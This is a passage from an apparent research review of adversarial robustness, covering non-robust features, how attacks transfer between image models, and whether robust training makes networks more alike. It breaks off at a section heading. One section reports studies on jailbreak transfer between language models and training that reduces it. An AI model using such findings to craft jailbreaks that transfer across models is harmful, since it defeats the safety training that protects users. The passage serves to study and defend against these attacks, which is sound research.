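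In one experiment, they tried to remove the non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image, adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network represented it much like the original, and gave it the original's label. The new images should then contain mainly the features that the robust network used. They trained a new network on these images without adversarial training and tested it on real images. The attack budget in the table is 0.25 in the $\ell_2$ norm.

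| Training | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial training, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% |
| Ordinary training, images matched to an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% |

Ordinary training on the changed images was enough to produce a fairly robust network. The control in the last row shows that the gain came from the robust network's features, not from the matching procedure.

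Their more surprising experiment kept only the non-robust features:

1. Take a training image, such as a cat, and choose a different class, such as dog.
2. Alter the image slightly until an ordinary network classifies it as a dog. To a person it still looks like a cat.
3. Label it "dog", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network on these images, then test it on real, correctly labelled photographs.

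A person could not learn the correct classes from this dataset. Yet when Ilyas and colleagues chose the new classes at random, the new network classified 63.3% of real CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, compared with 10% by chance. The figure for a simplified version of ImageNet was 87.9%.

They also ran a harder version in which every class was relabeled as the next one. For example, every cat was labeled a deer. The visible features were now consistently paired with the wrong label, so a network could have fitted the training set by learning to label anything that looks like a cat as a deer. On real photographs, however, the new network gave the true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label only 16.2% of the time, so it had relied more on the invisible patterns than on the visible objects.

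These experiments undermine the hope that accidental cues will fade. The patterns in them predict the right label in unaltered photographs, so they aren't chance correlations, and a model that captures the statistics of its data more fully would probably keep them. They still may not be properties of the cats and dogs themselves. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether such features are real aspects of the world, and some could be by-products of how people take and process photographs. More varied data might remove patterns that hold in only one dataset, but not those that hold in every dataset.

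### Objections and later tests

Several researchers offered other explanations for the mislabelled-image results. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suspected that the alterations also carried faint traces of robust features. A linear classifier restricted to robust features learned enough from the random-class dataset to reach 23.5% on real photographs, so leakage probably explains some of the 63.3% result from that dataset. When trained on the shifted-class dataset, the classifier reached only 6.8%, below chance. The 43.7% result from the shifted-class dataset is therefore more trustworthy, although it is lower.

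Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, showed that the alterations aren't needed. Wallace trained a network briefly, collected the 18,768 training images that it got wrong, and labelled them with its mistaken answers. A new network trained only on these unaltered, wrongly labelled images classified 49.7% of real photographs correctly. Wallace argues that the wrong labels leak information about the first network, so the second partly copies it. Ilyas and colleagues reply that this is consistent with their view. They reason that the second network must be copying features, since it can have a different architecture, and that these features must be useful, since copying them helps on real photographs.

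Nakkiran's objection shows that some adversarial examples contain no useful features and exploit quirks of a single network. Nakkiran designed attacks to fool one network while ten others still gave the right answer. A new network trained on the resulting mislabelled images scored just 2.5% on real photographs, compared with 23.7% when the images came from a standard attack of the same size. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such examples exist, since they claim only that non-robust features are one cause of vulnerability. If models become more alike, these quirks might become rarer, but non-robust features useful to all the models would remain.

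The basic finding has held up. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) repeated both versions of the mislabelled-image experiment on CIFAR-10 and again found that non-robust features were enough for learning. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the claim to medical imaging.

The best evidence for the optimistic side comes from *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether non-robust features are useful for anything besides classification with labels. The researchers trained networks on CIFAR-10 images that contained either mainly robust or mainly non-robust features. They used four training methods: learning from labels, matching altered copies of an image, filling in missing patches and removing noise. They then measured how well each network's representation supported classification,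 relative to the same method trained on ordinary images. In the worst case, robust features kept 79% of that performance and non-robust features only 31%.

Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. That fits the idea that training on more tasks makes a model less likely to rely on accidental cues. However, they extracted the features from networks trained with labels, and other training methods may each have non-robust features of their own. DINOv2 was trained without labels and still lost nearly all its accuracy under small attacks. Li and colleagues also found that representations learned without labels from the robust images were largely non-robust, so removing one method's shortcuts doesn't seem to be enough to make a model robust.

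Non-robust features sometimes hurt ordinary accuracy too. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unaltered test images on which robust models do better than standard ones, and attributes the standard models' mistakes to non-robust features. Training for accuracy should discourage a feature to the extent that it causes such mistakes. But adversarially trained models are less accurate overall, which suggests the features they give up help more often than they hurt.

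Interference and non-robust features may be parts of one explanation. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, trained toy networks on 30 strong features and 70 weak ones, and adversarial training made them drop exactly the weak ones. With fewer features to store, the networks had less superposition. The setup partly determined this result, because the strong features were 30 times as large, so a network lost very little by dropping the weak ones. Nobody has yet shown this in a full-sized model.

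If useful non-robust features are a property of the data, separately trained models should tend to learn the same ones, and an attack that reverses them in one model should often work on another.

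## Do models with similar representations fall to the same attacks?

Models with similar representations sometimes fall to the same attacks, but similarity scores predict this poorly. Models derived from the same base model share many weaknesses, while separately trained models share some, and how many depends on their architecture, their training and the kind of attack.

As models converge, they might acquire the same weaknesses instead of losing them. An adversarial image built on a freely available model could then work against many others. Checking one model's answer against another's would also offer less protection, because both would tend to make the same mistake.

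### Shared and total vulnerability

Attack transfer depends on how much two models' weaknesses overlap, which is separate from how many weaknesses each model has. Suppose an attacker can fool model A on 90 of 100 images, and 36 of those attacks also fool model B, a transfer rate of 40%. With improved versions of both models, the attacker can fool A on only 50 images, and 30 of those attacks also fool B. The transfer rate has risen to 60%, even though fewer attacks fool A and fewer fool both models.

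Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, express this in terms of gradients. Call the model used to build the attack the source, and the model under attack the target. Let $g_s$ and $g_t$ be the gradients of their losses with respect to the input, and $\theta$ the angle between these gradients. If the attacker moves the input a small distance $\epsilon$ along $g_s$, the target's loss rises by about

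$$\epsilon\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta .$$

An attacker who knew $g_t$ could raise the target's loss by $\epsilon\|g_t\|$, so the length of $g_t$ measures the target's total vulnerability to small changes. A transferred attack does a fraction $\cos\theta$ of that damage. If $\cos\theta$ rises from 0.2 to 0.6 while $g_t$ shrinks to a quarter of its length, the fraction triples, but the transferred attack does 25% less damage.

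Transfer also depends on the shape of the source model's loss surface. If the surface is irregular, the attacker may settle on a peak that exists only in that model. Demontis and colleagues tested classifiers of handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, all tiny by current standards, and found that simpler source models, whose losses vary less, tended to produce attacks that transferred better. A change in transfer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that two models have become more or less similar.

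### Two networks that compute the same function

Even perfect representational similarity doesn't settle whether an attack will transfer. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, prove this for a simple network with output $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is a representation of $H$ values and $w$ is the readout. They build a second network by rotating the representation with a matrix $Q$ and adjusting the readout to match:

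$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{T}w .$$

The two rotations cancel, so $\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$ for every input, including an altered photograph. A change to the pixels therefore does the same harm to both networks.

The result is different if the attacker adds a vector $r$ directly to the representation. The first network's output changes by $w\cdot r$ and the second's by $\tilde w\cdot r=w\cdot Qr$. For a given length, the most damaging $r$ points along $w$, and the fraction of its effect that transfers is

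$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta ,$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle through which $Q$ turns $w$. The harm is equal only if $Q$ leaves $w$ unchanged. With two dimensions, for instance, the first network might read only its first activation, so the attacker increases that one. After a quarter turn, the second network reads only its second activation, and the same attack does nothing.

If $Q$ is a random rotation, $Qw$ is equally likely to point in any direction, and in a space of many dimensions almost all directions are nearly perpendicular to $w$. On average $R$ is zero, since the attack is as likely to push the second network's output the wrong way as the right way. Its average size, ignoring the sign, is

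$$\mathbb{E}|R|\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}} ,$$

which is 1.2% for $H=4{,}096$. Gupta and colleagues describe the harm as falling exponentially with $H$, but this is true only of the chance of a large transfer. At $H=4{,}096$, the chance that $R$ exceeds 10% in either direction is below three in a billion. The average size falls much more slowly, and halving it takes a representation four times as wide.

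Rotation doesn't affect CKA or the mutual nearest-neighbour score, so both are 1 for these networks. Even with perfect scores, one attack can transfer completely between two networks while another barely transfers.

The result about inputs matters more for most real attacks, because an attacker who can only send photographs to a system can't add a vector to its representation. But real networks don't compute exactly the same function, and the proof doesn't show how much they can differ before attacks on the input stop transferring.

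### The same contrast in trained networks

To see whether trained networks behave like this, Gupta and colleagues trained ten ResNet18 classifiers on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seed and each reached about 95% accuracy. They took 20 images of one class and looked for a single change that would make a network assign them all to another class. They optimized this change against one, three, five or seven of the networks and tested it on others.

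Changes to the pixels worked almost as well on the new networks as on those used to find them. Changes to an internal layer worked much less often on the new networks, even when they were optimized against several networks or allowed to be larger. Changes to the first layer occasionally transferred, perhaps because the networks hadn't yet diverged much there. The test is small, but its results fit the derivation well, even though networks trained from different seeds surely differ by more than a rotation.

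Language models gave a similar result. Changes to one model's internal vectors rarely transferred to an independently trained model, but they often transferred among 13 versions of a Llama model saved at different stages of fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between two models' vectors for the same text was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for independent models. Cosine similarity compares the vectors number by number, so, unlike CKA, it changes when one model's space is rotated.

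CKA separated the two groups less clearly. It was above 0.99 for the fine-tuned versions, but some independent pairs also reached 0.99, probably in part because of the inflation that Gröger and colleagues identified. The comparison used only 100 prompts, for which even unrelated random vectors of 4,096 values would have a CKA of about 0.98. The chance level for real representations is lower, but a score of 0.99 is still weak evidence that two models are alike.

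Gupta and colleagues use the same idea to explain why earlier researchers failed to find images that compromise many vision-language models at once. In the models they studied, an adapter maps each image into a language model's vector space, and the adapters of different models do this in very different ways. For the language model, an altered image is more like a change to the representation than a change to an input shared across models.

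### Do altered images move representations together?

An attacker can also alter an image's pixels to change its representation. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, used this to test how far networks share features. They altered a photograph until a ResNet50 represented it much like an unrelated one, then checked whether a second network also represented the altered photograph and the unrelated one alike. They repeated the test with versions of ResNet50 adversarially trained at various perturbation budgets.

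The table gives the average cosine similarity between the two photographs' representations in the second network, for three versions of the source. It also shows how often a separate attack made the second network predict a chosen wrong label. All the attacks had a budget of 16/255. "Slightly robust" and "very robust" mean that the source was trained with $\ell_2$ budgets of 0.1 and 5.

| Second network | Chosen label, standard source | Chosen label, slightly robust source | Cosine, standard source | Cosine, slightly robust source | Cosine, very robust source |
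|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| DenseNet121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.58 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 39.6% | 68.9% | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The cosines can be compared only within a row, because some networks give fairly similar vectors even to unrelated photographs. CLIP, for example, has a cosine of 0.53 with the standard source, but it almost never gave the chosen label.

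Attacks built on a standard ResNet50 often made other convolutional networks predict the chosen label, but transferred much less reliably to those networks' representations. Springer and colleagues conclude that transfer between standard networks may rest on a small overlap in features, or on a few features especially easy to manipulate. If so, strong agreement on ordinary photographs doesn't extend to altered ones. Attacks built on slightly robust networks transferred better to every network tested, including transformers. Springer and colleagues think this is because a slightly robust network uses features that overlap with those of all the others, whereas a very robust one ignores many of the non-robust features that standard networks rely on.

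*Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) offers a different explanation. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and a small subset of ImageNet, adversarial training made the source's loss surface smoother but its gradients less similar to the target's. At small training budgets the added smoothness mattered more and transfer improved, but at larger budgets the reduced similarity mattered more and transfer got worse. On this account, better transfer doesn't require more shared features. Springer and colleagues' test can't easily rule this out, because it also involves building an attack on the source, which a smoother loss would help.

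Zhang and colleagues also found that several common ways of varying the training images made gradients less similar and made attacks transfer less often. The source models that did best on ordinary test images produced some of the least transferable attacks, which counts against the idea that better models automatically share more weaknesses.

### Does similarity predict transfer?

Models that perform almost equally well can have quite different weaknesses. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (Hwang, Han and colleagues, 2022) compared 69 ImageNet classifiers with accuracies between 79% and 83%, measuring how often an attack on either model in a pair fooled the other. The models fell into ten groups. The most important factor was the basic architecture, such as whether a model was a convolutional network or a transformer, but the design of the input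 layer also mattered. Because the study used attack transfer itself as its measure of similarity, it can't show whether representational similarity predicts transfer.

*The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (Klause and Bunzel, 2025) tested this directly on 20 convolutional networks and found no consistent correlation between the networks' similarity, measured by CKA, and how well attacks transferred between them. The data had little chance of revealing one, because CKA ranged only from 0.32 to 0.57 and more than half of the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time after transfer, with little difference between networks. Those rates are also suspiciously high, since attacks succeeded only 87% of the time on the networks they were built for, where they should normally do better.

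The evidence for a link is stronger in language models. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) compared 380 model pairs and found that jailbreaks transferred more between models that were more similar on benign prompts. Making one model more similar to another also increased transfer between them.

The link may not hold across model families, however. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) reports a rank correlation between CKA on harmful prompts and attack transfer of 0.91 within families but −0.34 between them. These figures come from only 13 models in three families, and each model appears in many pairs, so they are less certain than they look. Differences in overall vulnerability could also explain the negative correlation, because a model with weak safety training will fall to many attacks even if its representations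 are unlike the source model's.

Wertheizer and colleagues then trained five models to represent harmful prompts less like another model did. The success rate of transferred attacks on a Mistral model fell from 36% to 1.1%. In one pair of models, CKA fell by 0.63 on harmful prompts and changed by only 0.01 on benign ones. Two models can therefore remain about as similar on ordinary text as before while sharing far fewer weaknesses. But the training also directly encouraged refusals and reduced the success of white-box attacks in 21 of 25 tests. Some of the fall in transfer must come from the models being less vulnerable overall, and it isn't clear how much.

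### Does transfer grow with scale?

None of these studies isolates the effect of model size on transfer. Gupta and colleagues suggest that if representations converge with scale, a single attack on internal vectors might eventually work on many models, but they leave the effect of scale to future work. Angell and colleagues found that similarity predicted transfer better among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but this could be true even if larger models shared no more attacks than smaller ones.

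Larger networks may be easier to fool with transferred attacks but less effective as sources of them. In Klause and Bunzel's experiments, the average success of transferred attacks rose from 79% against ResNet18 to 87% against ResNet152. Larger networks also tended to be poorer sources, and the network that was easiest to fool with transferred attacks, a large RegNet, was the least effective source for 8 of the 14 attacks. Transfer between two large networks could therefore be higher or lower than transfer between two small ones. All of this is tentative because of the odd success rates, although the finding about sources agrees with that of Demontis and colleagues.

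Attacks also sometimes fail to transfer between capable models. The nearly blank images that fooled one version of CLIP almost never fooled another, even though both were trained with the same objective. Researchers had optimized those images for a single encoder, so a method designed for transfer would probably do better.

More fine-tuning data doesn't necessarily remove weaknesses inherited from the original model. *TransferBreaker* (2026) fine-tuned two speech recognition models, Whisper-Medium and Wav2Vec2-Large-XLSR, on Polish parliamentary speech. Increasing the training data from 30 hours to 1,000 steadily improved their transcription of ordinary recordings. But on recordings containing attacks built on the original models, the word error rate fell by only 4 to 5 percentage points and stayed near 82%. If many products are fine-tuned from a few open models, they could inherit the same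 weaknesses whether or not separately trained models converge.

### When robust models share weaknesses

Adversarial training can reduce models' total vulnerability within its budget while increasing the overlap between their vulnerabilities outside it. In *Defense That Attacks*, Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025) adversarially trained 36 image classifiers with a budget of 2/255. Most kept between 30% and 40% accuracy under a white-box attack at that budget, while undefended models usually keep almost none. The researchers then measured transfer at a budget of 16/255, using a selection of these models and their standard versions. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on the attacked images, so a lower figure means more transfer.

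| Source of the attack | Standard targets | Robust targets |
|---|---|---|
| Standard models | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Robust models | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Robust targets resisted attacks built on standard models better than standard targets did, but they were much more vulnerable to attacks built on other robust models. Awad and colleagues argue that robust models rely on the same meaningful parts of an image, such as an ostrich's head and legs, so an attack that disrupts those parts affects them all.

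The result is harder to interpret because the attack budget was eight times the training budget, and the robust models had already lost most of their accuracy to white-box attacks at 5/255. The experiment therefore shows that their remaining weaknesses overlap, not that adversarial training made them easier to attack at the budget used in training. Some altered images may also no longer have shown the original object clearly, in which case a person might have made the same mistakes.

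## Does training for robustness make models more alike?

Training for robustness makes image networks more alike, though not in every respect. Adversarially trained networks share more of the features they rely on than standard networks do. They also represent ordinary photographs more similarly on some datasets but not others, and their predictions can agree less often than those of standard networks.

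Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022) provide the main evidence in *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All*. They compared networks of different architectures and found that similarity rose with adversarial robustness. To show this, they first had to deal with a weakness in the usual measure of similarity.

### Image inversion

Ordinary photographs are a poor test of whether two networks use the same features, because features tend to occur together. *A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives the example of one network that recognizes cats by their ears and another that recognizes them by their tails. Most photographs that show a cat's ears also show its tail, so the two networks' activations rise and fall together. CKA is therefore high even though the networks rely on different parts of the cat.

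Image inversion separates features that usually go together:

1. Choose a target photograph $t$, such as a cat, and a seed photograph $s$ from another class, such as a toucan.
2. Run the target through network A and record its representation, $f_A(t)$.
3. Change the seed's pixels by gradient descent to minimize $\|f_A(s)-f_A(t)\|$, with no practical limit on the size of the change.
4. Do the same for many pairs of photographs, show the altered images to networks A and B, and compute the CKA between their representations.

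If network A uses only tails, gradient descent adds a tail to the toucan but no ears, because ears wouldn't bring its representation closer to the cat's. Network B responds to ears, and the toucan has none, so the similarity score falls.

Jones reports an average CKA similarity of 0.67 between nine ImageNet architectures on ordinary photographs, and much lower scores on inverted ones. Adversarial training raised similarity again. The more robust a network became, the more similar it was to every other architecture, regardless of how robust the other was.

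Some researchers had already proposed that networks learn the same features whatever their architecture or random starting point, an idea called the universality hypothesis. Jones and colleagues' results suggest a modified version, in which networks do so only if they are constrained enough, for example by training for robustness. If so, studying one robust network could reveal a good deal about the others.

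In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) inverted images through standard and adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks, changing a seed image until the network represented it almost exactly like a target image. With a standard network, the result usually still looked like the seed, whereas with an adversarially trained one it looked like the target.

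Engstrom and colleagues then limited how far the image could move from the seed. The standard network's representation still came close to the target's after a small change, but the robust network's did so only when the limit was much larger than the one used in its training.

This suggests that Jones and colleagues' result may be partly due to clearer test images. Inverting through a standard network produces something like a toucan with a faint pattern, which only networks with the same non-robust features will represent as a cat. Inverting through a robust network instead produces visible cat features, which any competent network might recognize. Similarity could therefore rise even if robust networks have no special resemblance to one another.

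### Do robust networks ignore the same changes?

A closely related experiment in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, 2022) suggests that clearer images aren't the whole explanation. For each original photograph, the researchers started from random pixels instead of a seed photograph and searched for an image that network A represented almost identically to the original. They then measured the CKA between network B's representations of the originals and of these substitutes. A high score means that B also represents them almost identically, so the two networks are insensitive to the same changes, which Nanda and colleagues call shared invariance.

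The experiment used pairs of ResNet18 networks, A and B, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random starting points. B may share more of A's invariances than A shares of B's, or fewer, so the table gives two figures for each pair. The worst-case search also tries to move B's representation as far as possible from the original.

| Pair of networks | CKA, ordinary images | Shared invariance | Worst case |
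|---|---|---|---|
| Both standard | 0.97 | 0.61, 0.56 | 0.09, 0.06 |
| Both adversarially trained | 0.94 | 0.93, 0.94 | 0.10, 0.08 |
| One of each | 0.54 | 0.41, 0.51 | 0.05, 0.07 |

On images made with a robust network, a second robust network scored over 0.9 but a standard network scored only 0.51, which suggests that clear images are not enough for a high score. Robust networks seem to share something that standard networks lack, which fits Awad and colleagues' finding that attacks transfer well between robust networks. However, the images were grown from random pixels and may be unusual inputs for a standard network, so this comparison doesn't fully settle the matter.

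The 0.41 figure is for the robust network on images made with the standard network. Jones and colleagues also found that the overlap between robust and standard networks was asymmetric. The asymmetry may be related to Springer and colleagues' finding that attacks built on slightly robust networks transfer unusually well.

The worst-case figures seriously limit the idea of universality. Even two networks with the same architecture and the same adversarial training shared almost no invariance on images found by a search for ones that separated them. The search was not constrained to stay close to the original images, so it went far beyond the changes that adversarial training covers.

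How alike robust models become also depends on the method of adversarial training. Nanda and colleagues compared ordinary adversarial training with two variants, TRADES and MART, which use different loss functions. The three networks had similar accuracy both on clean inputs and under attack, but their shared invariance was only around 0.5 in most comparisons. Chance differences in training can't explain this, because two networks trained by the same method scored above 0.9. There seem to be several ways to be robust within the same perturbation budget, and the choice of loss helps determine which one a network learns.

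Other evidence is more favorable to the hypothesis. Adversarial training increased shared invariance even between a network trained on CIFAR-10 and one trained on CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Ghofrani, Yaghouti and Jamshidi (2023), in *Rethinking Robust Contrastive Learning from the Adversarial Perspective*, instead varied the learning method, training networks from labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, or by both. Beyond the early layers, standard networks trained by different methods had very dissimilar representations, and adversarial training made them much more similar. However, the comparison appears to have used attacked images. An attack greatly changes a standard network's representations, so it may have caused some of the dissimilarity between the standard networks.

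### A wider test of the hypothesis

Jones and colleagues used only ImageNet and relied heavily on CKA, which can be inflated for reasons unrelated to what networks have learned. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) repeated the comparison on ImageNet-1k, a 100-class subset called ImageNet-100, and CIFAR-10. Their networks had $\ell_2$ training budgets of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, where 0 means standard training. For CIFAR-10 they stopped at 1 because the images are so small. They compared networks only with others trained on the same data at the same budget.

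They also used three similarity measures besides CKA, in case the result depended on it:

- Procrustes similarity rotates one set of representations to fit the other as closely as possible, then measures the distance that remains.
- Jaccard similarity resembles the mutual nearest-neighbour score with $k=10$, but divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of different neighbours in the two lists. If they share five, the score is 5/15, or 0.33.
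- Representation topology divergence compares how the points connect into clusters and loops.

| Dataset | Architectures | Similarity on inverted images | Similarity on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | 7 | Rises with robustness | Rises with robustness |
| ImageNet-100 | 4 | Rises with robustness | High overall; only Jaccard significantly related to robustness |
| CIFAR-10 | 7 | Rises with robustness | Lower overall; only Jaccard significantly related to robustness |

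The choice of similarity measure made little difference on ImageNet-1k, so Jones and colleagues' result wasn't just an artifact of CKA. The inverted-image result also held on every dataset. But robustness did not always make models more similar on ordinary images.

The two datasets that didn't follow the trend are limited evidence against it. Four architectures give only six pairs at each budget, which makes a trend on ImageNet-100 hard to detect, especially if similarity is already high. On CIFAR-10, the networks' accuracy on ordinary images at a budget of 1 ranged from 57% for a ResNeXt-50 to 86% for a ResNet-18. Networks that differ this much might have dissimilar representations regardless of robustness. But if robustness made networks universal "regardless of exact training conditions", as originally hypothesized, this variation shouldn't matter so much.

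### Similar representations, different predictions

Klabunde and colleagues also checked how often two networks gave the same label. As robustness increased, average agreement fell on ordinary images but rose on inverted images for both ImageNet-1k and CIFAR-10.

Part of the fall on ordinary images probably comes from lower accuracy. Adversarial training at a budget of 3 reduced ResNet-50's ImageNet-1k accuracy from 75.8% to 62.8%, and DenseNet-161's from 77.4% to 66.1%. If two networks have accuracies $a$ and $b$ that add up to more than 1, their agreement must lie between

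$$a+b-1\quad\text{and}\quad 1-|a-b| .$$

Agreement is at its minimum when the networks are right together as rarely as possible and never make the same mistake. The possible range is 53% to 98% for the standard versions of these two networks and 29% to 97% for the robust versions. If agreement fell from 80% between the standard versions to 70% between the robust ones, it would go from 59% of the way up the possible range to 61%, so by this measure the networks would have become slightly more alike.

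Although agreement fell, Klabunde and colleagues found that it rose relative to the possible range. They give this little weight because the minimum of that range is so unrealistic, and they note that robust networks could have agreed far more often than they did. Both points seem right. The fall in agreement is good evidence against strict universality, but it doesn't establish that robust networks make less similar decisions than standard ones after accounting for accuracy.

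They then tested whether the most robust ImageNet-1k networks disagreed because they represented the disputed images differently, which an average over all images could hide. CKA and the other two global measures gave higher similarity for images on which the networks disagreed than for those on which they agreed. Jaccard similarity was slightly lower for the disputed images, by less than one neighbour out of ten.

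The remaining possibility was that the networks differed in their readout, the final layer that turns a representation into a label. Two networks could both represent a photograph as halfway between a beagle and a basset hound but label it differently because their boundaries between the breeds are in slightly different places. To test this, Klabunde and colleagues replaced each robust network's final layer and trained the new one for 30 passes through the ImageNet-1k training set, leaving the representation unchanged.

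The new readouts agreed with one another more often than the original readouts of either robust or standard networks. The exceptions were some pairs that included ResNet-18, whose new readout performed poorly. The new readouts were less accurate than the originals, but lower accuracy would normally reduce agreement, so it is unlikely to explain the increase. The new readouts also lost some robustness.

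Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original readouts hadn't finished converging. Earlier layers tend to stabilize first during training, so the final layer may receive a stable representation only near the end. Another possible reason is that the new readouts all had the same simple training, apparently on ordinary images, whereas the originals were trained on attacked ones. Retraining the readouts of standard networks in the same way would help separate these explanations.

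In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) also fitted new readouts and got a similar result. For each pair of classes, such as cars and planes, they found the direction in a network's representation that best separated the two. An image's position along that direction shows how strongly the network favors one class over the other. They then measured how closely these positions correlated between two networks among images of the same class. Adversarially trained ImageNet networks correlated markedly more with one another than standard networks did. Together with the retraining experiment, this suggests that robust networks hold similar information about the classes but don't always use it in the same way.

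### Stable representations and accuracy under attack

A network whose representation barely moves under attack should usually be robust, but the defence that looks best by stability may not look best by robust accuracy. In *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026) trained 48 small networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Three had standard training, and the other 45 covered three kinds of adversarial training, five budgets and three random seeds.

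Displacement is the average distance an attack moves an image's representation, divided by the typical distance between two unaltered images. A second measure is how often an attacked image still has its own original among its ten nearest neighbours. Both measures compare a network with itself, so they can't show whether different networks are alike.

The $\ell_\infty$-trained networks lost the least accuracy when each network was tested against the attack used in its training. But averaged over all three attacks, their representations were the least stable at the three highest budgets. At the highest budget, their displacement was 0.233, and only 30% of attacked images still had the original image among their neighbours. The networks trained with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) had the most stable representations.

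The main reason for this reversal is that the attacks weren't equally strong. FGSM moves every pixel by the full budget $\epsilon$. The study's $\ell_\infty$ attack moves only the pixel with the largest gradient that far and the others less, in proportion to their gradients. At the same budget, an undefended network lost 23 percentage points of accuracy under FGSM but only 5.5 under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. The $\ell_\infty$-trained networks looked robust partly because they were tested with a weaker attack.

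When every network faced FGSM at the highest budget, accuracy and stability ranked them in the same order:

| Training | Accuracy lost, percentage points | Displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 86 | 0.414 |
| $\ell_\infty$ attack | 72 | 0.300 |
| FGSM | 33 | 0.206 |

Displacement and lost accuracy still weren't interchangeable measures. $\ell_\infty$ training reduced displacement more than half as much as FGSM training did, but it reduced the loss of accuracy only about a quarter as much. A readout can fail if even a fairly small movement takes the representation across a boundary.

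These results come from networks with two small hidden layers and single-step attacks, so stronger attacks might change the figures considerably. Ismalej and colleagues also compressed the representations into three dimensions before calculating these distances, which could distort them. Ghofrani and colleagues' results on larger networks still support the general link between robustness and stability. Training with bigger budgets made the networks' representations of attacked and unattacked images more similar, especially in the later layers.

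### Why the result doesn't work in reverse

Adversarial training can make networks both robust and more alike, but making networks alike by other means won't necessarily make them robust. *Causes and Consequences of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* reports that models become more similar when they share more training data or more of the same task, neither of which has an obvious connection with robustness. It also reports that, among vision models, attacks transfer more between models that are more similar.

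Nanda and colleagues' experiments contain a direct counterexample, in which the two standard networks were slightly more similar on ordinary images than the two robust ones. In a related test at an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, a standard ResNet18 had 0% robust accuracy, compared with 51.5% for an adversarially trained one. Nobody could have used similarity on ordinary images to identify the robust networks.

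Training makes networks more alike by ruling out some of the solutions they could learn. Ordinary training with a larger model and more data rules out solutions that predict the data poorly, while adversarial training rules out those whose predictions an attacker can easily change.

The earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones shows the difference. Suppose one group of models converges on the most accurate classifier for ordinary data, and another on the strong feature alone. Models from different groups agree on about 95% of ordinary inputs, but on less than 6% when the weak features are attacked, because the attack fools only the first group. The second group converged because its models learned to be robust, so we can't infer from it whether the first group's convergence will lead to robustness.

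Making a network more like a model that is already somewhat robust can still help. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) used a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Among robust CIFAR-10 classifiers on the RobustBench leaderboard, robust accuracy was weakly correlated with similarity to the diffusion model's representations. Differences in ordinary accuracy might explain this correlation.

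They then tested the idea by adding a term to the adversarial training loss that pulled the classifier's representation of an attacked image towards the diffusion model's representation of the original image with some noise added. This consistently improved both ordinary and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

In this case, greater similarity to another model improved robustness. But a simple readout trained on the diffusion model's representation already resisted small perturbations better than a standard network did. The added term also directly trained the classifier to represent attacked images like unattacked ones. Two undefended models that become more similar on ordinary photographs get neither benefit.

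Measuring shared invariance as undefended networks grow would better test whether scale has a similar effect. Nanda and colleagues did something similar with data instead of network size, enlarging a ResNet18's training set from 5,000 images to 45,000 in steps of 5,000. Shared invariance between each version and the one before it rose and then levelled off, both with and without adversarial training. However, the share of training data that successive versions had in common also rose, from half at the first step to almost nine-tenths at the last, which may be why the networks became more alike.

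## Do models converge on human concepts or only on each other?

Models classify most ordinary inputs as people do, but each model's concepts also include huge numbers of images that no person would include. Models share some of these mistakes, while others occur in only one model.

A model's answer to an altered photograph is wrong only relative to a correct answer, which people usually supply. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) argues that adversarial examples come from a mismatch between human and machine judgment. On this account, a network learns a rule for classifying images that is close to the human one but not identical, and an attacker searches for images that the two rules classify differently.

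### How many images count as a cat?

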